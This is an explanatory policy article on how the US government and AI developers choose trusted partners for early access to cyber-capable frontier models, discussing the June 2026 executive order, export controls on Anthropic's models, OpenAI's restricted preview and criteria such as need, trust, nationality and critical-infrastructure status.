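# Selecting trusted partners for early access to frontier AI models: the criteria governments can use

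## What early access to a frontier model is, and why someone must choose who gets it

Early access to a frontier AI model means that selected outsiders can use it before its developer releases it generally. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the best existing ones, and its developer is a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) dates the practice to April 2026, when Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model, and OpenAI its GPT-5.5-Cyber, to approved security partners. Both models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the developers wanted defenders to have them first. In the United States, organisations that get such access are usually called trusted partners, and the federal government has helped choose them since June 2026.

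The models that count as "frontier" change over time. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), calls the term a "moving relative benchmark". RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as its examples. *Cybersecurity Professionals First*, from the software industry's trade group BSA, names newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos. A model that needs special handling this year may not need it next year, so BSA wants a way to lift the restrictions promptly once equivalent models are available.

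### One capability, two uses

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers did not intend, such as reading other people's files or taking over the machine. To find one, a model reads the program's code, guesses where it might fail, writes an input meant to trigger the failure, runs it and checks the result. It can repeat this many thousands of times. A successful search produces the flaw's location and a working method of attack. A defender needs the location to write a repair and the method to confirm that the flaw is real, but an attacker needs both as well.

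Developers train their public models to refuse much of this work, which also hinders defenders. OpenAI therefore offered approved defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails so they could hunt for bugs, study malware and reverse-engineer attacks, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Early access can thus mean getting a more dangerous version of a model as well as getting it sooner.

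The first month of restricted use gave some idea of how many flaws Mythos can help find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, R&D World reports, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team judged the false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's figure, unlike Mozilla's, counts bugs found rather than fixed, and finding a bug protects nobody until someone acts on it. Neither figure measures how many of these flaws an attacker would have found, or how soon.

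### The defender's head start

The value of going first depends on time. Call the head start *H*: the number of days between a partner's receiving the model and attackers' having something comparable. Let *d* be the number of days the partner takes to find a given flaw, and *R* the time for remediation, which means confirming the flaw, writing a fix and installing it on the affected systems. Early access protects a system from that flaw only if

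*d* + *R* < *H*.

Suppose attackers get a comparable model 90 days after a trusted partner gets early access (all numbers here are invented). The partner finds a flaw in hospital software on day 10, the supplier writes a patch in 20 days, and the slowest hospital installs it 75 days later, on day 105. For the last 15 of those days, attackers can use their model to find and exploit the flaw at that hospital. Hospitals that installed the patch within a few weeks were protected before attackers caught up. Publishing the patch may even have increased the risk to slower hospitals, since attackers can study a patch to learn what it repairs.

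Nobody controls *H*. It ends when any developer releases an equivalent model or a partner leaks the original. Conner notes that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build frontier models. A selector can influence *d* and *R* by choosing partners who find flaws quickly and can get them repaired.

A developer can avoid choosing who gets early access only by releasing the model to everybody on the same day, which sets *H* at zero, or by keeping it from everybody, which leaves the flaws in place until someone else builds an equally capable model. Any option in between requires a list. Until June 2026 the developers wrote the lists themselves, and Axios described security vendors, researchers and infrastructure operators scrambling to get on them. Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at Comcast, writing for Aspen Digital, object that no single company can see the full range of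 technology in use across communications, energy, industrial control and finance, so a private list may leave whole segments of infrastructure uncovered. Comcast would probably qualify under the rules they propose, but their point about visibility still seems right.

Garg and colleagues take as their precedent coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom by which a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the affected company time to fix it before publication. In the early years, researchers sometimes published flaws immediately on mailing lists such as BugTraq, and companies sometimes denied that the flaws existed. The custom developed from the late 1980s around a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University and eventually became an international standard. Garg and colleagues want models to follow the same sequence, with a phased release so that repair begins before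 the capability spreads.

The precedent is a better guide to when to give access than to who should get it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a browser knows to tell the browser's maker. A model that can find flaws in almost any software has no such obvious recipient, so someone has to choose who gets early access.

### The procedure in the June order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave three cabinet secretaries 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a procedure for powerful models. They were the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence agency); and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure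 Security Agency (CISA, the civilian agency for network defence).

The agencies must first develop a classified process for measuring what a model can do in cyber operations, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, the Director of CISA and others. Mingyan Iris Liu, in a policy memo within the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), criticises this arrangement because NSA helps to set the standard and then applies it, with no outside expert who could catch errors.

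"Covered frontier model" is therefore a narrower category than "frontier model", and the test for it concerns only cyber capability. OpenAI also restricts a life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, over biosecurity concerns, but those concerns would not bring it under the order. The order's public text does not give the threshold, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The agencies finished a fuller framework in early August, but the White House has not published it. According to people briefed on the framework, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it limits the category to closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either the capabilities or the risks. Leaving out open models makes some sense, because once a developer has published a model for anyone to download,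 there is no early access left to allocate.

A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days, under agreed protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against untrustworthy insiders. The order does not state a purpose for this access. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) cites press reports that officials were to use the 30 days to find and address vulnerabilities, and that the original plan was for 90 days, which had worried the industry.

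Only then do the partners come in. Under the last step, developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access. It is easy to misread the timing here. The 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and many summaries have turned this into 30 days before release to the public. Just Security calls that reading mistaken, and the text bears it out. (The word "other" also implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. In ordinary use the term means an organisation outside both the developer and the federal government's own testers.)

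The order sets no minimum or maximum for how long the partners then have the model to themselves. A bank planning a repair programme would want to know the minimum, while the maximum would matter to everyone else. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), interprets the order as contemplating a narrower release to partners in place of immediate public release. Just Security goes further and thinks it at least possible that a developer and the government might never release a model broadly. This is more the furthest outcome the text allows than a forecast, but it follows from the lack of a time limit.

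All of this is voluntary. Section 3 states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) accordingly tells clients that public release does not depend on government approval, though Conner argues that export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later made the scheme voluntary in name only. The Congressional Research Service warns that if major developers decline to take part, their models will go unexamined. Those developers would also choose for themselves which partners get early access.

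Section 2 of the order tells CISA to facilitate access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", for state and local authorities and for infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This provision is not linked to the joint selection in Section 3, and it is unclear whether these small operators would get models early. Section 2 also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, in which government, the AI industry and infrastructure operators coordinate the search for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, which can benefit organisations that have no access to a model.

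### A purpose without criteria

The order gives a reason for selecting partners, "to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure", but this rules out few candidates. A water utility plainly serves the second aim, and almost any technology company could argue that it serves the first. The order does not specify whether a partner must serve both.

The order gives no selection criteria beyond that phrase. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, written for the law firm's clients, observed that the order does not define "trusted partner" or list qualifications. The order also has no rule for resolving disagreements between the developer and the government about a candidate. Commentators even disagree about who leads the selection. IAPS, an AI policy institute, describes the government as helping developers,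 while A&O Shearman sees a federal role in determining who gets early access and on what terms. A firm that the developer and the government both reject has no remedy under the order, which creates no right enforceable in court.

The August framework might have filled the gap, but Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who the partners would be, or whether foreign governments could qualify. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Even so, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggests that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America right now". The criteria therefore have to come from somewhere else, starting with the trade-offs a selector faces.

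### The conflict, and three questions inside it

Each partner given early access may fix flaws that also affect people who are not partners. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, for example, everyone who updates the browser is safer. But each partner also adds leak risk, the chance that the model, its access credentials or its findings reach an attacker through that partner. The Federation of American Scientists memo calls early access "a risk to be managed and a benefit to be allocated". Leaked findings are as worrying as a leaked model, because an attacker who has a list of unrepaired flaws in a widely used product can exploit them without the model.

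Giving early access to very few partners wastes the head start, because most of the software that matters belongs to firms left off the list. But if the list is very long, the head start may end early for everyone, including the partners who were careful. The right length depends on who the candidates are, and discussions of that tend to confuse three questions: who needs the model, who can be trusted with it, and who would use it best.

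Existing descriptions of a trusted partner muddle need, trust and use. The term itself refers only to trust. The Congressional Research Service gives "critical infrastructure companies" as its example, which concerns need. The title of BSA's proposal puts "cybersecurity professionals first", which mostly concerns use. The proposal itself is better, because it separates impact, stewardship and capability, which correspond fairly closely to need, trust and use. This division is useful, even though BSA speaks for software companies, some of them likely candidates for early access, and its factors can be expected to suit them.

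Need depends on what would happen if the flaws in an organisation's software went unrepaired. A rural hospital's need is high by this measure, but it may have no staff who can run the model and no right to alter the software it buys. Such a hospital needs the repairs but may not need the model, since the repairs could reach it through its supplier, the clearinghouse or a security product it already uses.

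Trust covers both a candidate's intentions and its ability to keep the model secure. BSA would look at a candidate's record of lawful conduct, who owns and controls it, its ties to countries of concern, and whether it can keep unintended users away from the model. A large manufacturer with skilled engineers and opaque ownership might need the model badly and use it well, but still fail on trust, because its need doesn't reduce the risk of a leak.

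Using early access well requires technical skill and the standing to get flaws repaired. BSA asks for experience coordinating repairs with software makers, open-source communities and customers. A small security consultancy might find more flaws in a week than a bank finds in a year, even though the consultancy's collapse would affect few people outside the firm. Selecting partners only by need would exclude the consultancy and might leave many flaws unrepaired.

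A government can examine these questions using four criteria. The first is whether a firm operates critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would gravely damage a country's security, economy, public health or safety. The second is how much the firm controls of its sector stack, the layers of software, hardware and services on which most operators in the sector depend, because a repair made there can reach all those operators. The third is whether the firm can guard the model and remediate the problems it finds. The fourth is external harm, the loss that the firm's failure would cause to people other than its owners.

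## Whom the United States has admitted since June 2026

The federal government began admitting partners before it had announced how it would choose them. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, restored access to one of them for a list of American organisations, and asked OpenAI to limit a new model to a small group of customers. It published no criteria with any of these decisions, so we can only infer what officials looked for from who got in, what the letters required and how the companies described their customers. We can learn a fair amount about the role of nationality from that evidence, but much less about the four criteria.

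### The export controls of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use model with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a companion model with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, would go to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, including the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme. Anthropic was still choosing who received the model, and its criterion was prior access.

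Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Mayer Brown's client briefing, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign staff in the United States. The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

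The dispute had begun after an Amazon researcher found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Fable 5 and Amazon's chief executive reported it to officials, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic replied that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the market for months. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. If Stamos is right, the controls added little security, because an attacker could have used another model. The administration also objected to Anthropic's conduct, saying the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department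 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*.

The letter relied on two legal grounds. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, which is more relevant to selection, lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of "diversion" to military intelligence users in countries of concern, including China and Russia. Diversion means that a controlled item reaches someone other than its intended recipient, which is close to what this reference calls leak risk. The concern was a few countries' intelligence services, but the order applied to every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown calls that scope "without precedent".

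The firm also doubts that remote use of a model is an export at all. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software over the cloud is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the directive set aside.

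The 12 June letter in effect selected users by one criterion, their nationality. It did not consider whether a user's employer ran a power grid, wrote software that a whole industry used, or was able to repair anything. Under the rule, a foreign engineer at an American utility lost access while an American hobbyist kept it. In practice both lost access, because the developer could not apply the nationality test. Governments therefore also have to consider whether a developer can check a criterion in the time allowed. An organisation's nationality is much easier to check than that of its individual users.

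Some of the roughly 200 users of the older Mythos Preview kept their access. The network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had it, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which drew on a Bloomberg report. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join Glasswing but learned on 19 June that it would get no access. The Next Web concludes that the pattern follows the export rule and not any judgement of merit. That is plausible, but three organisations are a small sample. Cisco and Dragos also already had the model, while ENISA was waiting to start, so Anthropic may have frozen all new admissions, or only foreign ones. The company had not explained how it decided, and the directive did not appear to settle which existing users could keep the preview.

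### Annex A

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, saying he had found that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) broke the news, reporting that the decision covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The letter listed them in an attachment, Annex A.

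The letter did not lift the block on Fable 5, so for several days about a hundred organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while nobody could use Fable 5, the safer one. That makes sense only if officials had switched from judging how dangerous each model was to judging who would use it. Reddie sees a wider change, in which regulators worry less about whether a model should exist and more about who should have it, under what conditions and for what purposes. If so, the list of partners becomes the main means of control, and how officials compile it matters a great deal.

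Nordqvist (2026) reported in *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model* that the administration had not said how it selected the organisations given access to Mythos 5. Nordqvist expected many Fortune 500 firms to be among them, but the names were not public. Anthropic said the model could go to US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which is the nearest thing to a criterion (quoted by Fatimah, 2026, in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*).

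Read strictly, that phrase covers a power company, which operates infrastructure and defends it, but excludes a security firm such as Dragos, which defends other companies' infrastructure and may operate none. Anthropic also described the group that day as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", as quoted by Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. This description seems to cover two kinds of organisation and is probably the better guide. On that reading, the list served two of the criteria, because infrastructure providers would qualify by what they run and cyber defenders by their skill in finding and repairing flaws. Both descriptions are Anthropic's, however, and Anthropic may not know why the government approved the list.

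In the letter itself, Lutnick applied a different test, based on trust. Axios, which saw the letter, reports that the department evaluated the "diversion risks" and that Lutnick then judged the safeguards adequate. In the passages that reporters have quoted, he does not mention need or say what partners should do with the model. Those passages do not require partners to look for flaws in shared software, report what they find or help others install repairs. A listed company could apparently have used Mythos 5 only on its own private systems.

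The Fortune 500 ranks American companies by revenue. Large companies can do more damage when they fail, so a partner list full of them might reflect concern about external harm. It might equally reflect which companies were already customers, or which had the staff to answer a government's questions within two weeks.

### How much of the list was Anthropic's own

The controls had interrupted a release that Anthropic had planned for its own partners, and Annex A may have restored at least part of it. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, had Mythos through Glasswing in early June, according to Wingrove and Metz. Annex A had more than 100 entries. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company was working to "restore their access", which implies that most or all of the approved organisations had been users before.

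If every entry came from Anthropic's existing partners, the government would have readmitted a little over half of them and left out most of the rest. If the list includes any newcomers, it left out even more of the existing partners. Either way, officials did more than simply approve Anthropic's choices, but they probably selected from a pool that Anthropic had built for its own reasons.

The organisations on the list were American, so some of the partners left off it were surely foreign, but some were American too. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported a few days later that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government to expand access to further partners in Glasswing, "domestic and international". Nationality cannot explain why the American partners were excluded. Perhaps they had weaker security, mattered less to infrastructure,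 or had ownership that raised concerns. Officials may also have run out of time. An American firm that was left off had no way to tell which of these reasons applied, or what it would need to fix.

One reported concern does point to a more specific test than nationality. Semafor reported that Washington had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly meaning a South Korean telecommunications provider. South Korea is an American ally, so the objection was to the company's connections rather than its home country. The same test could apply to American firms, many of which have Chinese owners, suppliers or subsidiaries. It is not known whether anyone applied it to the firms on Annex A.

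### Foreign employees, and a list that can change

The letter's terms for foreign employees solved a problem the first directive had created. American export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Once the government treated access to Mythos 5 as an export, a bank in New York could not let an Indian engineer on its security team use the model without a licence.

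The 26 June letter dropped the licence requirement for the entities on Annex A "and their foreign national employees", and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The test now applied to the organisation rather than the person. An Indian engineer at a listed bank was covered, for example, and the bank decided which of its staff could use the model. This is workable, and most companies already handle sensitive systems this way. It also makes a partner's ability to guard the model much more important, because the government no longer examines individual users, and a careless employer on Annex A was a greater leak risk than a careful foreign firm left off it.

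On its face, the exemption covers employees and does not mention contractors. Many operators rely on outside firms, some of them abroad, to maintain and patch their systems. A foreign contractor not employed by a listed entity would apparently still have needed a licence, which might have slowed work on fixing vulnerabilities at the firms that do the least of it themselves. The controls did not last long enough for this to become a serious problem.

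Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. This power is useful if a partner loses control of its credentials, because every hour of continued access may help an attacker and removal through a lengthy procedure would come too late. But Axios reports no stated grounds for removal, and the same power would let the government remove a careful partner halfway through its work.

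That matters because a partner needs time to use its access to find and fix flaws. Suppose that an electricity company spends its first two weeks mapping old control software and preparing tests (again, the numbers are invented). If it comes off the list on day 15, it has done the preparation and may hold half-confirmed findings, but has no model to check them with. A firm that expects this could reasonably decide to look only for flaws it can find quickly, or not to commit staff at all. Limiting removals to security grounds, and allowing a short period to finish confirming known flaws where that is safe, would keep most of the benefit of the removal power while disrupting partners' work less.

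### The list outlasts the controls

The controls ended on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that, after an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", the controls in the 12 June letter "are withdrawn", according to *Trump administration lifts export bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

By then, Anthropic had promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release so that they could test them for weaknesses, and to assign dedicated research teams to the government's concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It had also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. These commitments cover how a developer handles its models and don't address which partners should have access or why.

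Only some of those who would have had Mythos 5 on 9 June could now use it. It remained available to a selection of US organisations "following the US government's approval", according to Enterprise AI World, with the wider group of partners to follow after more talks. Nobody now needed a licence to use the model, so the legal requirement behind Annex A had gone, but a government-approved list stayed in place. Anthropic presumably preferred to keep to the list because the government had just shut down two of its products within hours and the company wanted permission to add more partners.

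From this point, selection in the United States rested on agreement between the government and the developers, roughly as the June order had envisaged, though the agreement followed a good deal of compulsion. The change was mixed for candidates. One drawback was that a voluntary understanding between a company and the Commerce Department need not include a legal test, whereas an export licence has one, however vague.

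### OpenAI's twenty customers

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began the next day, within hours of the Annex A letter.

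The restricted release came after OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for about a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). This sequence resembled the procedure in the June order, in which the government sees a model before partners do, although the agencies had not yet written the rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the public that day that the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer or the number of customers to stop at around 20.

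Accounts differ on what the government did. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI informed officials. Axios and O'Brien both report that the government approved the customers, which would mean it could remove names from the list. Approval is the likelier description, because the press accounts are more specific and OpenAI had reasons to choose a mild verb. Even if the government did approve the list, OpenAI probably drafted it, so the government would have been filtering OpenAI's customers, much as it may have filtered Anthropic's partners.

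OpenAI had not named any of the 20, and nobody had described them even as loosely as Anthropic described the organisations on Annex A. Nobody has publicly claimed that they ran infrastructure. OpenAI said the preview was meant to test whether its safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still do normal work, since the filters would sometimes block harmless requests. This purpose was rather different from giving defenders a head start, and it required customers with varied and demanding work. A software company with thousands of programmers would be a good test site, unlike a water utility with a two-person computer department, however important the utility was to the public.

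The restriction also covered all three versions of the model. Sol was the most powerful, Terra balanced power and cost, and Luna was fast and cheap. If the only aim was to keep the strongest cyber capability with defenders, restricting Sol might have been enough, although OpenAI reported strong improvements in cyber capability for all three. OpenAI said that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text, and that it had found bugs and parts of attacks in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself. The model was below the critical level on OpenAI's own scale.

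OpenAI expected to add companies to the preview the following week. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch, in an article quoted by the Center for American Progress. Twelve days may be enough to find many flaws in a well-organised code base, but few operators could confirm them, obtain a patch from a supplier and install it everywhere in that time. The general release still had safeguards, so it didn't give attackers the whole benefit at once. Even so, the preview was too short for the choice of partners to make much difference to infrastructure repairs. It makes more sense as a trial run of the product and of the government's new role.

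OpenAI disliked the arrangement. It said in its statement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI sells access, so it has a commercial reason to prefer wider release, but its objection about defenders is hard to dismiss. With only 20 places on the list, most infrastructure operators in most sectors would have been left out even if operators had received every place.

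### The White House takes over, or says it does not

In mid-July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme that brings government and companies together to find and fix vulnerabilities. It appears to be the clearinghouse that the June order called for, but CNBC reported a larger role than the order gives it. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models. One source also said that the government would have to explicitly approve who took part in future releases to partners, which left the future of Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, in doubt.

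The claim rests on two anonymous people. A White House official, also anonymous, denied it, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Other outlets repeated the story, including Quartz (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, but both relied on CNBC, so neither independently confirms it.

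The events of June count against the denial, at least as a description of how access had worked until then. Lutnick had attached a list of approved organisations to his letter, and a White House request had turned an open launch into a preview for 20 customers. Both accounts could be true in a narrow sense, because a company may have a legal right to release its model to anyone and still find it unwise to admit a partner to whom officials object. The distinction makes little practical difference to a firm that wants access, because it needs approval from both the developer and the government.

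If the clearinghouse does choose partners, it could in principle choose them well. A body that receives reports of flaws and tracks patches would soon know which companies find serious problems, which repair them quickly and which products cause trouble across a sector. That would be better evidence than a company's description of itself, but CNBC's sources did not mention a test based on it.

### The August framework

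On 4 August, officials reviewed the completed framework for frontier models at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading AI companies, and those present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that were not invited did not learn its contents.

The companies that Fortune names build models or the chips that run them, and they are the ones handing models over. A hospital group, a bank or a maker of industrial controllers wants to receive a model, so it would care most about the part of the framework that governs partners. Developers can tell their customers what they know, but this gives well-connected customers an advantage over outsiders with a stronger case for access.

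The details made public concern the government's own review. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that the framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30 days in which the government can examine it before release (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026). The framework also calls for storage in a high-security environment and requires detailed logs of who uses the model. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single office controls the review. Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside the framework.

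None of the reported provisions is a factor for selecting partners, but the handling rules may hint at what the government will expect of them. If the government thinks a model needs secure storage and access logs while officials examine it, it would be odd to give the same model a few weeks later to a company that could provide neither. A sensible candidate would prepare to meet those standards. But this is an inference from rules for a different stage, and the framework might require much less of partners or leave the matter to developers.

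Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes sense because a test of an early version may reveal little about the finished product. But it puts partners at a disadvantage, because the developer wants to sell a nearly finished model and will be impatient to launch after up to 30 days of government review. Unless the framework reserves a minimum time for partners, their stage is the easiest one to cut short, as the 12 days for GPT-5.6 suggest.

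CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework, and The Information described confusion over the trusted partner programme the same month. The framework was still secret in mid-October, more than four months after the June order, so firms that wanted to become trusted partners had no public criteria to meet.

### Nationality as a criterion

Nationality is the only clear pattern in the record. The June controls excluded all foreigners, and the organisations reported to be on Annex A were American. But nationality does not correspond to any of the four criteria. For example, a Dutch electricity operator runs infrastructure as critical as a Texan operator's. Nationality is mostly a substitute for trust, and it is unclear how good a substitute it is.

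There is a reasonable case for admitting domestic firms first. American authorities can inspect a domestic company, subpoena its records and prosecute its staff, but abroad they depend on another government's help. Foreign intelligence services may also be able to compel or infiltrate companies in their own countries, the danger that the export rules on military intelligence were written to address. Speed may be the best argument. If the head start lasts only weeks, officials have no time to trace the ownership of a thousand foreign applicants, and admitting domestic firms first lets work begin at once. A government can also fairly say that it has a duty to protect its own population first.

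But two of the administration's own decisions show that nationality is a rough substitute for the actual danger, because in both cases officials looked at something closer to it. They admitted foreign nationals under Annex A as long as they worked for listed organisations, so they evidently accepted that a good employer can manage the risk. Their concern about the South Korean company was about links to China, which a firm in any country may have.

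How much a domestic list harms allied operators depends on who makes the software. If a flaw is in an American product, an American supplier with early access can repair it, and a bank in Frankfurt will receive the same patch as a bank in Chicago. Allied operators then lose less than they might fear, but they still lose preparation time. They learn of the flaw when the patch appears, which is also when attackers can start to study it.

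The loss is greater when the product comes from an allied country. Nokia of Finland and Ericsson of Sweden supply equipment to American mobile networks. If the list excludes them, American telephone companies have to look for flaws in equipment whose source code they may not have and which they cannot repair themselves. The rule is meant to protect the United States, but it leaves part of the country's own infrastructure unprotected. A third case is software that a foreign bank or utility has written for itself. No American partner will examine it, so its flaws will remain until the bank or utility gets a capable model.

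Excluding allies also does not stop the capability from spreading. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented its Kimi K3 model, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*. That comparison covered general performance and may not hold for finding software flaws. If it holds even approximately, a European utility that waits for Washington's permission loses much of its head start while attackers get a comparable tool elsewhere. The utility might also use the Chinese model for its own defence, which the restriction was not meant to encourage.

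The law did not require an all-American list. Lutnick's letter removed the need for a licence to "export" and "reexport" Mythos 5 to the entities named in Annex A, and officials could have named a German grid operator or a Japanese bank there too. Under a workable rule, officials might admit domestic firms first, for speed, and then allied suppliers whose products are widely used in the United States, if they pass checks on ownership and links to countries of concern. The allied government could do part of the vetting, and it would have to accept some responsibility if a leak followed. This would take longer than simply barring foreign companies. The delay would probably be worthwhile for a supplier like Ericsson, but probably not for a foreign company whose software nobody else uses. That company's own government may be better placed to help it.

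Semafor reported in June that European officials and others had expressed frustration at their new dependence on decisions in Washington. The European Union declined to comment when Axios asked about the new framework in August, and the United Kingdom did not reply.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities and the risk of misuse, and American developers had been cooperating with it. At some point the Trump administration asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed this request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions about it.

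The original request is hard to justify as protection against leaks. The institute is part of a close ally's government, has expertise in this kind of testing, and would rank above most of the companies on any plausible ranking by trust. The administration gave no public reason for the request, but a wish to finish American tests first or to keep control of the process would explain it better.

The reversal allows developers to cooperate with the institute but does not require them to. It also does not directly help British companies. The institute can measure how well a model breaks into software, but it does not run a payment system or maintain the code in a power station. Two days after the Telegraph's report, Conner still considered it an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A British bank that wants a model before release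 must therefore persuade an American developer, and probably American officials, without knowing what either will require.

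## Whether a firm operates critical infrastructure

Anthropic said that the organisations on Annex A "operate and defend critical infrastructure". Congress defined critical infrastructure in 2001, in *Critical infrastructures protection* (42 U.S.C. 5195c), as systems and assets, physical or virtual, that are "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

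The law doesn't set a numerical threshold for "debilitating" in deaths, dollars or days of outage. It also applies to systems and assets rather than companies. A railway might own one bridge that meets the definition and a thousand that don't, so a government that wants to select firms has to decide how much critical property a firm must have to qualify.

### Sixteen sectors

Presidents have grouped American infrastructure into sectors and assigned at least one federal agency to work with each. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists 16 sectors: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, the defence industrial base, emergency services, energy, financial services, food and agriculture, government facilities, health care, information technology, nuclear power, transport, and water.

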